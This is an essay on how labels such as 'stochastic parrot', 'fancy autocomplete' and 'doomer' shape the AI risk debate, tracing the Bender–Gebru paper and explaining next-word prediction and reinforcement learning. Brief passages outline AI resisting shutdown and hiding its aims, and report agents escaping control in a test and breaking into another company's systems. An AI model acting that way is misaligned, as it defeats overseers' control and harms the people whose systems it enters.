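# How rhetorical labels have shaped public and expert debate over AI risk

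## What are these labels, and how could a label change a debate?

The debate over AI risk is about how much harm artificial intelligence may do, to whom and how soon. Few people in it keep to neutral terms. They describe AI systems as "stochastic parrots" or "fancy autocomplete", call one another "doomers" and "accelerationists", and divide the research between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". These are labels, short names that also convey a judgement. "Doomer", for instance, means someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe, but it also implies that the person is a little unhinged. How fair a label is doesn't determine how much it changes the debate, so its effects need separate evidence.

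Two well-known writers fell out over such words in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the prospect of extinction by AI seriously, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate, on the ground that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, and denied ever having called Alexander names. He stood by the view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He also claimed some friendlier names for both of them. They were both "rationalists", he wrote, and both committed to effective altruism, at least in its lower-case version. (With capitals, Effective Altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. The small letters let Pinker keep the ideal and leave the movement.)

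In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and then impugn his honour. Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose subtitle contrasts "AI safety" with "AI doom".

Pinker and Alexander disagree about how capable AI can become. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment like everyone else. Alexander replies that each generation of AI has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to put the limit just below human level. They would disagree about this whatever words they used, which is the basic reason it is hard to tell what the labels add.

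### What the argument is about

Most of the names for machines refer to language models. A language model is a computer system trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, which changes its behaviour a good deal. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* illustrates the difference with a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that lacked this further training. Given the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented political history and did not give a name.

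An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) is hostile to the idea that AI poses such a risk but gives a fair outline of the reasoning, which it traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine can gain abilities without gaining good values, and training may leave it with a goal its designers never intended. Whatever the goal, the machine has reasons to stop people from switching it off, gather resources, and hide what it is doing until it can succeed.

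Researchers in the "AI safety" camp work mainly on that danger and on other catastrophes from advanced AI. Those in the "AI ethics" camp work mainly on harms from systems already in use, such as bias, the mistreatment of workers, and the concentration of power. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue at length in *Views on AI aren't binary* that this two-camp picture is a caricature, but they do find a real underlying difference. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disagreements about urgency and money.

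Researchers and journalists were publishing on both worries by 2016. That year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, written by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, and the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants. FAccT and AIES, the two main conferences on AI ethics, began in 2018. GPT-2 came out in 2019, the paper that coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it overlooked harm already under way. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Alexander and others, appeared in April 2025 and has one ending in which an AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its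 AI agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into another company's systems. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. By December 2026 language models were writing software, attacking websites and solving famous mathematical problems (Alexander mentions Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow).

### Names for machines, for people and for fields

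The labels can be grouped by what they name and by who chose them. Some people chose their own labels, while others had labels imposed on them by opponents.

| Label | What it names | Who uses it | Judgement it carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic parrot | Machine | Critics of language models | It repeats words without understanding them |
| Fancy autocomplete | Machine | People who think AI overrated | It is a phone feature on a larger scale |
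| Doomer | Person | Mostly opponents | Gloom beyond reason |
| AI denialist | Person | Opponents | Refusal to see how capable AI is |
| AI risk denier | Person | Opponents | Refusal to see how dangerous AI is |
| Rationalist | Person | The bearers | Careful, unbiased thinking |
| AI safety | Field | The bearers | This work protects people |
| AI ethics | Field | The bearers | This work takes morality seriously |

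Even the term "AI" is disputed. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that the term has no coherent referent, and that people who protest against AI as though it were a single agent end up reinforcing the corporate power they dislike.

When a label for machines catches on, critics tend to coin another for the people who use it. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, lists three genres of "AI denialism" in the press, one of which is articles that call chatbots stochastic parrots. Mounk is criticizing people who think AI is feeble, while Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, is criticizing people who think it is safe. Many people fit only one description. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of extinction nonsense but is not on record as thinking AI is feeble. A reader who sees the word "denier"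 without context cannot tell which belief the writer means.

The names of the fields are loaded, though they look neutral. Bristow and colleagues examine each in turn. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system does not threaten the safety of the people it misjudges. Calling only one set of concerns "ethics" overlooks that the case for protecting future generations is also a position in moral philosophy. "Near term" can make the people who study bias sound short-sighted. "Long term" flatters those who apply it to themselves and is probably inaccurate, since loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade.

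A label is mainly evidence about the people who chose it, whether they were describing how they see themselves or naming an opponent. The acronym TESCREAL is an extreme example of a label coined by opponents. Critics use it to group seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, into one suspect ideology, and safety researchers object that it conflates distinct ideas. The way a label is used can also change. Alexander once wrote a post on why he was not as much of a doomer as some people, accepting the label but disputing how well it fit him. Critics now use "effective altruist", originally a chosen name, as an attack.

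### Four routes from a word to an effect

A label might suggest a conclusion about the thing it names, show which side a speaker is on, make a view risky to hold, or give institutions categories for sorting work and money. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is not evidence for the others.

A label can change a debate through inference by leaving out steps in an argument. Someone who hears that a language model is only a parrot may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The full argument is that a parrot does not understand what it says, that a thing that does not understand cannot plan, and that a thing that cannot plan cannot be dangerous. Each step needs a defence, but the label lets the hearer reach the conclusion without one. The Argument's column makes the related point that if "spicy autocomplete" and similar labels were accurate, they would be grounds for dismissing both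 the industry's hype and the warnings about AI.

However, people can accept such a description without drawing that inference. Mounk grants that chatbots predict the next word but answers that their abilities will transform the world however those abilities arise. Futrelle grants that AI agents feel nothing but is still alarmed by what they did. And some writers who reach the reassuring conclusion do supply the missing steps. Jacobin's essay on doomsaying compares a language model to a thermostat, then argues at length that "goals" in such a system are patterns an observer reads into its output, with no power to cause anything. A reader who comes away less afraid may have been persuaded by that argument rather than by the comparison.

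A label can serve as a badge of allegiance. When a speaker says "doomer" or "stochastic parrot", listeners guess which side the speaker is on before they have weighed the argument, and that guess affects how they receive it. The philosopher Joshua May and three co-authors claim that among some knowledge workers being anti-AI has become "an identity signal", a way to show moral seriousness and solidarity. This is an interpretation, which they don't support with measurements. They add that copying the opinions of one's network is natural and probably rational, which seems right, since nobody can check everything. But it becomes a problem when labels predict opinions too well. Bristow and colleagues borrow from conflict research the idea of a "surprising validator", a person whose support for a claim carries weight because it cuts across expected loyalties. If everyone's label predicted all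 their opinions, there would be no such people.

A label can change what people are willing to say. If holding a view earns people a humiliating name, some will keep quiet or soften what they say. Others will then think the view is rarer than it is, which makes it even harder to voice. People on all sides of the debate make complaints of this sort. Alexander accuses Pinker of spreading the message that people worried about AI "should be laughed out of the room". May and co-authors describe a pile-on awaiting anyone who departs from an anti-AI consensus. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an advocate's account, describes long threads "exposing" people who warn about AI. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers have suffered professionally for raising their concerns, and that safety researchers also see themselves as targets of punishment. Public complaints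 are a poor guide to how often labels silence people, because those who were silenced are missing from the record.

The last route requires no persuasion, because it works through the names institutions give their programmes. Suppose a funder opens a grant scheme called "AI safety". Applicants describe their work in those terms, the funder recruits reviewers from the field of that name, and a project on biased policing software looks out of place even if every reviewer thinks it worthwhile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the tension between the two fields increasingly shapes how governments, firms and researchers define responsible AI, and therefore which risks they prioritise and which they sideline. The claim is plausible, but it concerns the whole division between the fields, not just their names. Two fields that study different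 problems would compete for money whatever they were called, so the names have an effect of their own only where they divide the work differently from the problems themselves.

### Same content, different content

In research on political communication, *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) defines equivalence frames as logically equivalent ways of presenting the same aspect of an issue. For example, Pinker reports that Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will extinguish humanity range from one in five to one in three. The same estimates can be stated as a two-in-three to four-in-five chance that it won't. If people who are given the second version worry less, the difference is due to the wording, since both versions contain the same information.

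Changing the unit can have a similar effect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. A risk of exactly 10 percent over ten years, if it is the same every year, is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year, which sounds much milder.

Emphasis frames present different aspects of an issue, so the content changes along with the words. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) focuses on damage AI is doing now, in fields such as war and health care, rather than on a possible later catastrophe. Futrelle's article leads with rogue agents and extinction. Both are meant to alarm readers. If one alarmed them more than the other, the difference could come from the facts each selects, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. Political experiments mostly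 test emphasis frames, which made up about nine in ten of the frames in a review Brugman cites.

Labels fit neither category neatly. "Stochastic parrot" and "language model" can refer to the same system, as equivalence requires, but "stochastic parrot" also implies a claim about whether the system understands language. Brugman points to work by Sher and McKenzie showing that even when two wordings are equivalent, a speaker's choice between them carries information, such as whether the speaker favours the policy under discussion. Saying "doomer" likewise tells the audience something about the speaker. The closest thing to a clean experiment is therefore to change one label in an otherwise identical text, but even that cannot separate the word's effect from the effect of what the audience concludes about the person who chose it.

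### A test for the effect of a word

A label has had an effect if three conditions hold. First, a change in belief, behaviour or spending follows the label's use. Second, neither events nor the argument that came with the label can explain the change. Third, the change does not appear in comparable places where people don't use the label.

Suppose a poll had found people more worried about AI at the end of September 2026 than at the start. News outlets sorted the debate into camps during that month, as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) did, so the rise in worry would have followed the labels. But Coxon's resignation and new reports of agents breaking into websites came in the same weeks. The second condition fails because those events would worry people whatever labels the outlets used.

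Comparing audiences would not settle much either. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) presented the debate as one with many perspectives instead of two opposing sides, but people who choose NPR differ from people who choose other outlets. Translations allow a closer comparison. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) appeared in about a dozen languages on the same day. The German headline kept "Doomer" and "Booster", the French used "alarmistes" and "partisans", and the Portuguese used "céticos" and "entusiastas" (sceptics and enthusiasts), a much gentler pair. These readers saw different labels for the same events, but Germany and Portugal also differ in other ways, so giving the two headlines to readers at random would be a better test.

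The test is strict, and harder to meet on some routes than on others. An experimenter can change one word in a survey and compare the answers. But nobody can observe how 2018 would have gone if the conferences had had different names, and a researcher who dropped a topic for fear of being called a "doomer" is unlikely to have recorded the reason. If a large survey experiment finds no effect, that is decent evidence that a word does little to change readers' opinions, at least after one exposure. A failure to find an effect on careers or budgets may mean only that nobody had a way to measure it.

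## Where did "stochastic parrot" come from?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined "stochastic parrot" for a paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They presented it in March 2021 at FAccT, the AI ethics conference. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks in its subtitle whether language models can be too big. It answers in effect that they can, mostly for reasons to do with electricity, data and bias, and doesn't discuss the parrot until late in the paper.

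### A paper about size

Language models were growing fast when "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out. The paper lists recent models, from Google's BERT, with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion, more than four thousand times as many.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first considers environmental harm. It cites an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That is an extreme case, and the paper compares training a single BERT model without tuning to one flight across America. The authors cared more about who is harmed than about the total emissions. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the effects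 of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticizes how training data was collected. Developers were gathering hundreds of gigabytes of text from the web, and the paper argues that even this much text mostly represents the people who post a lot. To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of American Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the skew worse. The builders of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost pages written by and for gay people along with the pornography. When a collection is too big for anyone to document, nobody can find out what is wrong with it. The paper calls this "documentation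 debt" and recommends collecting only as much text as the budget allows someone to describe.

Bender and colleagues also thought the race to build larger models was misdirecting research. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences cited BERT, and researchers were putting much effort into measuring how such models did on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues argued that the models passed these tests by manipulating the form of language, sometimes by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, and that researchers learned nothing from the scores about how to build a machine that understands language.

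The arguments in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" don't depend on the metaphor. Apart from the title and page headers, the phrase appears three times in ten pages of text: in the heading of the sixth section, at the end of the sentence that defines it, and in a passage about speech recognition.

### The sentence that introduced it

The defining sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning", and calls it a "stochastic parrot". "Linguistic forms" are words considered as marks or sounds, apart from what they mean. "Stochastic" means random, but with definite probabilities. If a model gives "mat" a 60 percent chance of coming next and "sofa" a 30 percent chance, the program will pick "mat" about twice as often.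 In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview about the metaphor, Bender responded to the objection that a parrot produces nothing new by saying that the word "stochastic" is there to show that the machine parrots, but not verbatim.

The reasoning behind the sentence concerns readers as much as machines. When two people talk, each assumes that the other means something, and works out what it is by guessing who the other person is and what they both know. Readers do the same with a stranger's writing. They can't easily stop when a machine has produced the text, so they credit the machine with an intention they have supplied themselves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that any meaning a reader finds there is an illusion. Text that nobody meant also has nobody accountable for it. A footnote in the paper suggests that one way to recognise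 real communicative intent is to check whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was wrong, but it looked like something a person had meant. Other people later said "only a parrot" to mean that there was nothing to worry about, but the paper used the term to warn about this kind of convincing output.

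The passage on speech recognition narrows the claim. Captioning software can use a language model to choose among possible transcriptions of speech, where the words come from a speaker who meant them. The authors ask how to reduce the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping them for captioning. By this wording, whether a model is a stochastic parrot depends on how people use it. Bender recalled in the 2025 interview that in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, most language models were still components of larger systems, and that the authors thought they were "on thin ice" in worrying so much about generated text.

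### Two earlier parrots

Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a post published that May, reported two similar earlier phrases. The philosopher Regina Rini had written of a "statistical parrot" in July 2020, and an email from the computer scientist Stuart Russell had mentioned "randomized parrots" that September. Bender coined the exact phrase, as she confirmed to Garson O'Toole, who traces the origins of sayings. O'Toole (2022), in *Phrase*, reported her confirmation to a mailing list of word historians. At least three people had paired "parrot" with a word for chance in the second half of 2020, soon after GPT-3's release.

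Russell's place in this history is surprising because he is one of the best-known scientists to warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and the four researchers who wrote the parrots paper replied to it with a critical statement. So a precursor of the phrase came from the camp that people now use it against. Someone can consistently think that the models of 2020 repeated words without understanding them and still fear what later machines, perhaps built on other principles, might do. The paper itself gives examples of harm from machines that, on its account, understand nothing.

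### How Google made it news

The paper was in the news three months before the conference, though few papers on language technology get any press. On December 2, 2020, Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, said on Twitter that the company had forced her out over it. Two days later, MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described the draft's contents.

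Gebru and Google have never agreed on whether she was fired or resigned. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) opens with a video meeting in late November at which an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or take her name off it. Gebru also sent some colleagues an email that criticised Google's record on hiring minorities and described how it had reviewed her paper. She said Google then fired her. The Swaddle reported at the time that Google's leadership maintained she had resigned. Google said that the draft left out relevant research, and that it accepted her departure after declining her conditions for staying, which included learning who had criticised the draft. Many of her colleagues didn't believe this. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing what they called a dismissal,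 according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. In their introduction, Costello and the other interviewers relay a rival explanation, that the paper's criticism of Google's technology had alarmed the company. They add that both women had complained about diversity and censorship inside Google.

The published paper shows traces of the quarrel. It lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". It has four authors, but Bender's slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), also credit Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators.

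Bender's page of links to press coverage, also called *Stochastic Parrots*, gives a rough idea of what the news was about. Of the 14 items from before April 2021, eight have "Google" in the headline and none has "parrot". Only three of all 34 items, which run to January 2024, use the phrase in the headline, and one of those is in Spanish. Bender selected the items, so the proportions are approximate. Still, journalists were plainly writing about Google and the researcher it had lost, and readers met the phrase further down, if at all. Nobody can say whether the phrase would have spread without the firing, but the paper certainly would have had fewer readers.

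### From conference paper to word of the year

The phrase "stochastic parrot" did not become famous as soon as the paper did. In October 2022, O'Toole nominated it as the most interesting phrase of 2021, conceding that he was a year late. He expected people studying computational linguistics to know it, but evidently thought that others might need an explanation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Within days the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u" to a very large audience. The joke implied that if people also produce one word after another from what they have heard, the description is no criticism of the machine. Bender said in the 2025 interview that Altman was belittling human beings so that he could make bigger claims for his systems.

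The phrase then spread to newspapers and magazines. La Repubblica called ChatGPT "soltanto un pappagallo" (only a parrot) in March 2023, according to *Media*, Bender's list of her press appearances. That November The New Yorker published "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?", a title that relies on readers recognizing the phrase. The American Dialect Society chose it as its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM", and the language columnist Ben Zimmer wrote about it in The Wall Street Journal in January 2024. By then some people were using it as a verb. Companies have also used it as a name for themselves and their products.

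Researchers have also cited the paper widely, though the citation count is harder to interpret. Costello and the other interviewers, who spoke to Bender in October 2024 and published in 2025, put it at over 8,000. They don't name the database, and counts vary a good deal between databases, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. It also includes researchers who cited the paper for its points about energy or bias, or to disagree with it, so it is weak evidence of how many accept the metaphor.

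On the test set out earlier, it is hard to credit the phrase with much of this attention, since the firing explains the first wave and ChatGPT the second. The phrase may have contributed by being the part of the paper that people remembered. It was named a word of the year, while other terms from the paper, such as "documentation debt," were not.

### What people mean by it

In its narrowest sense, "stochastic parrot" is barely a criticism. It describes a program that produces text by drawing each word at random, using probabilities it has learned. Most people who use the phrase mean that the machine understands nothing, as in Le Monde's October 2024 headline for an interview with Bender, "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding".

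Some go further and treat the phrase as a forecast that events could contradict. If a model can only recombine its training data, it should fail on problems unlike any in that data, and making it bigger should not help much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks the phrase "unkind to parrots" but says it captures something real, once put the chance that current approaches would fail to reach artificial general intelligence at about 90 percent. The paper contains no such estimate, although it expresses doubt that larger models are a route to understanding.

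The phrase is also an insult. Bender says that people who identify with AI took it as an insult to the machines and then began to use it against one another. She thinks it can't insult a language model, which has no inner life to offend, but that it is dehumanising when said about a person. This account is a little too generous to the authors. Bender herself says the metaphor comes from the verb "to parrot", not from the bird, and nobody uses that verb as praise, so people have reason to hear contempt in the phrase. In the same interview she speaks warmly of "ridicule as praxis", an idea from Alex Hanna, her co-host on a podcast about AI hype. The podcast started after the paper, so it can't show what the authors intended in 2020.

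Finally, the phrase can signal opposition to the AI industry. Someone who calls a chatbot a stochastic parrot may be thinking about data centres, artists' copyright, or how Google treated Gebru, and may have no particular view about probability. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the phrase lasts because it is so loose that critics who would disagree about nearly everything else can all endorse it. The post borrows the term "conflationary alliance" for this. It separates seven claims that people make with the phrase, ranging from the claim that a language model is a table of which words follow which to the claim that a machine lacks some ingredient of mind, such as a soul, that no computer could have. It complains that a critic who loses the argument over one claim can move to another without admitting it.

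The complaint is fair, but it applies in both directions. Someone who shows that a language model is more than a table of word frequencies has refuted the weakest of the seven claims and may think the others have been refuted too. That finding doesn't address the worry about accountability, which mattered most to the authors. The post's author accepts that no advance in engineering could refute this worry, and describes it as "caged" rather than killed.

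Using the phrase is a less reliable sign that someone thinks AI is weak than it appears, since even its four authors no longer share one view. Bender and Hanna's 2025 book calls these systems "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". That same year, Mitchell and a different set of co-authors argued on safety grounds against building fully autonomous agents, which they credited with abilities far beyond parroting.

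### Metaphor or hypothesis?

In 2026 two of the authors tried to correct the record. Mitchell published a post in March, and Bender published one in May. On June 30, IEEE Spectrum ran an interview by Gwendolyn Rak headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'". Bender's main points are that the phrase refers only to language models used to generate text, not to everything sold as "AI", and that it is a metaphor rather than a hypothesis, so it makes no sense to say an experiment has refuted it.

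The paper supports the point about scope. It defines a language model at the start as a system trained to predict strings of text, and the passage on captioning narrows the target further. But the public was unlikely to know this. In July 2025, the Swiss broadcaster RTS headlined an interview with a statement attributed to Bender that AI "est un perroquet stochastique" with no faculty of reasoning. The headline writer may have changed her words to shorten them, but people who argue against the broad version are at least responding to a claim published as hers.

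The claim that "stochastic parrot" is "metaphor, not hypothesis" is harder to accept. The defining sentence begins with a literal statement about what language models are and what they lack, which can be true or false, and the metaphor comes only after the colon. A page earlier, the authors say that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on tests, and they cite experiments as proof. Bender told her interviewers in 2024 that calling a language model a stochastic parrot was "just a description", but a description can be wrong. Most people who use the phrase also seem to mean it as a claim about what the machine can't do, and experiments can test several of the seven claims in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*.

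In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) offers a more limited defence of the phrase. Mitchell says the framing was meant to name a mistaken inference, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that fluent language models are intelligent. Mitchell is surely right that this conclusion doesn't follow, however capable the models become. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and someone who thinks a model is intelligent because it has proved a theorem, rather than because it writes smoothly, has not made this mistake.

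Salvaggio (2026), who respects the paper, goes through its defining passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and finds some claims stronger than others. The passage says that training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio acknowledges the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that, but replies that the text preserves the surface of their sharing and not the intent. He most doubts the claim that generated text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now train their models on people's ratings of answers, with an imagined reader in view. In his own version, the parrot is a system that writes fluently with no informed intention and "without accountability".

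That version is easy to defend, but it supports little of what people use the phrase to argue. A machine that nobody holds to account could still write software or break into a hospital's network, so calling it a stochastic parrot in this sense gives no reason to think the industry's promises are empty or the warnings about extinction overblown. Either conclusion needs a claim about what the machine can do. The authors make one when they deny that the text is grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can look inside a language model to see whether it contains one.

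## Are language models just fancy autocomplete?

Phone users know the limits of autocomplete, so calling a language model "fancy autocomplete" implies that it has similar limits. The people who first made the comparison mostly didn't mean it as criticism.

### From a product feature to a put-down

OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, described a system trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Programmers were soon using TabNine, a product built on GPT-2 that was literally autocomplete, suggesting the rest of a line of code as they typed. Its users liked it, and *Fun with GPT-3* (2020) describes being unable to imagine life without it after about a year. In *The Next Word*, Seabrook (2019) asked readers of The New Yorker where predictive text would take them. *Doctor GPT-3*, an explanation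 for beginners, recommends thinking of GPT-3 as "an amazing autocomplete function".

Companies had a reason to distance their products from the word "autocomplete". GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, advertised a preview of its coding assistant Copilot under the heading "More than autocomplete". After Copilot went on general sale at $10 a month, Shani, in *GitHub Copilot will (not) take your job*, asked whether it was an AI pair programmer or "a glorified autocomplete engine". Shani apparently wrote this in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, and was asking whether Copilot was worth its price.

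After ChatGPT's release, people used the comparison to argue about the whole technology. The blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) replied to people who saw language models as a gateway to artificial general intelligence. Most of it is a conversation in which GPT-3 produces text denying first that it is intelligent and then that it is "a fancy version of auto-complete". In *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (Pluralistic, March 2023), the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow compared the excitement about AI to the cryptocurrency bubble and predicted that people would one day feel silly about "our autocomplete worship". By that November, "glorified autocomplete" was common enough that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton brought it up himself to rebut it.

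None of these phrases has a known inventor, and each probably predates these examples. "Fancy", "glorified" and "spicy" mean much the same thing, though "spicy" is more of a joke.

### How next-word prediction works

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the" and, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has only three words that could follow.

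| Next word | Probability | Chosen if the random draw is | Penalty in training if this was the real next word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | 0.70 | below 0.70 | 0.36 |
| pot | 0.20 | from 0.70 to 0.90 | 1.61 |
| sink | 0.10 | above 0.90 | 2.30 |

The program writes by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If it draws 0.83, the next word is "pot". The program adds "pot" to the text and repeats the process for the following word.

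During training, the next word is already known because a person wrote the text. The training program penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the real word, so the penalty is larger when that probability is lower. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. When developers say they train a model to predict, they mostly mean repeating this process over trillions of words.

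The label "fancy autocomplete" is partly accurate, because phone keyboards do something related to what language models do. According to Illumin, an engineering magazine at the University of Southern California, a keyboard combines a guess about where the finger landed with statistics on how words connect, so it can suggest "good job" rather than "good hob". But a keyboard bases its suggestion on a few recent words, while a large language model can process a whole book.

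The extra context makes prediction a much harder task. If the sentence about the tea comes after a paragraph in which the woman finds a dead fly in it, "sink" should become the most likely word. A model that gives "sink" a high probability there must have learned something about flies, tea and what people will drink. Hinton made this argument to Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. He said that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", so training a system to predict well forces it to understand. "Forces" is too strong, because a model can also lower its penalty by memorising, and good average predictions can hide large gaps. But Hinton is right that the task doesn't limit a model to shallow understanding, since almost anything a person knows could help predict some sentence.

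### What later training adds

A model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. GPT-2, for example, continued a question about the president in 1880 instead of answering it. Developers therefore train such models further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the models' answers.

By 2026 the most important addition was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass a test. Suppose a model attempts an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The training program then makes the words in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in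 proportion to these numbers. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now favour whatever tends to end in a right answer, rather than estimating what a person would have written.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which measured how much reinforcement learning improved a model that had learned by prediction. Its researchers applied the method directly, without first showing the model examples of worked solutions. On a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent.

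Researchers disagree about how much of such a gain is new ability. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the ability mostly isn't new, because the original models could solve as many problems or more given enough tries. Neither answer supports the autocomplete label much. If the ability was already there, prediction alone produced more than the word "autocomplete" suggests, and if reinforcement learning created it, the label leaves out an essential part of the training.

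### One label, several claims

"It's just autocomplete" can describe how developers trained a language model, what computation the model learned to perform, or what it can do. As a description of training, the phrase is true of the first and longest stage but false of the later ones. People often treat that description as though it also settled what the model computes and what it can do.

*Against LLM reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the distinction well by calling language models artefacts of next-token prediction rather than next-token predictors. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproduction, but they ended up with drives such as family feeling and the pursuit of prestige, which they still follow while using contraception. The post also quotes Sam Altman making a similar comparison. The analogy shows only that a simple training target can produce something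 complicated, and finding out whether it did so in a language model requires studying the model itself.

An experiment with a much smaller network shows how a model's method can change while its training task stays the same. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a network with roughly 200,000 parameters to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It soon got almost every training example right but did badly on new sums, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its performance on new sums rose suddenly to nearly perfect. The researchers found that the finished network treated each number as a rotation around a circle. In effect, it added 100 and 20 by turning 100/113 of the way round, then another 20/113, and reading the answer from the final position. Describing the network only by its training would miss this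 change from memorised answers to a general method.

Defenders of the parrot metaphor sometimes use images that turn a description of how a model is trained into a claim about how it computes. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a 2026 essay that regards the metaphor as nearly perfect, describes a model as keeping a "statistical word ledger" that it updates after each guess and consults when someone types a prompt. This suggests a look-up table, but no ledger would have an entry for the essay's own example of an unfamiliar prompt, "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?", and the model still answers it. The model must be computing something from the words, and calling the process a ledger obscures what that computation is.

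### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that prediction can't lead to understanding is older than the parrot phrase. Emily Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, published it in 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

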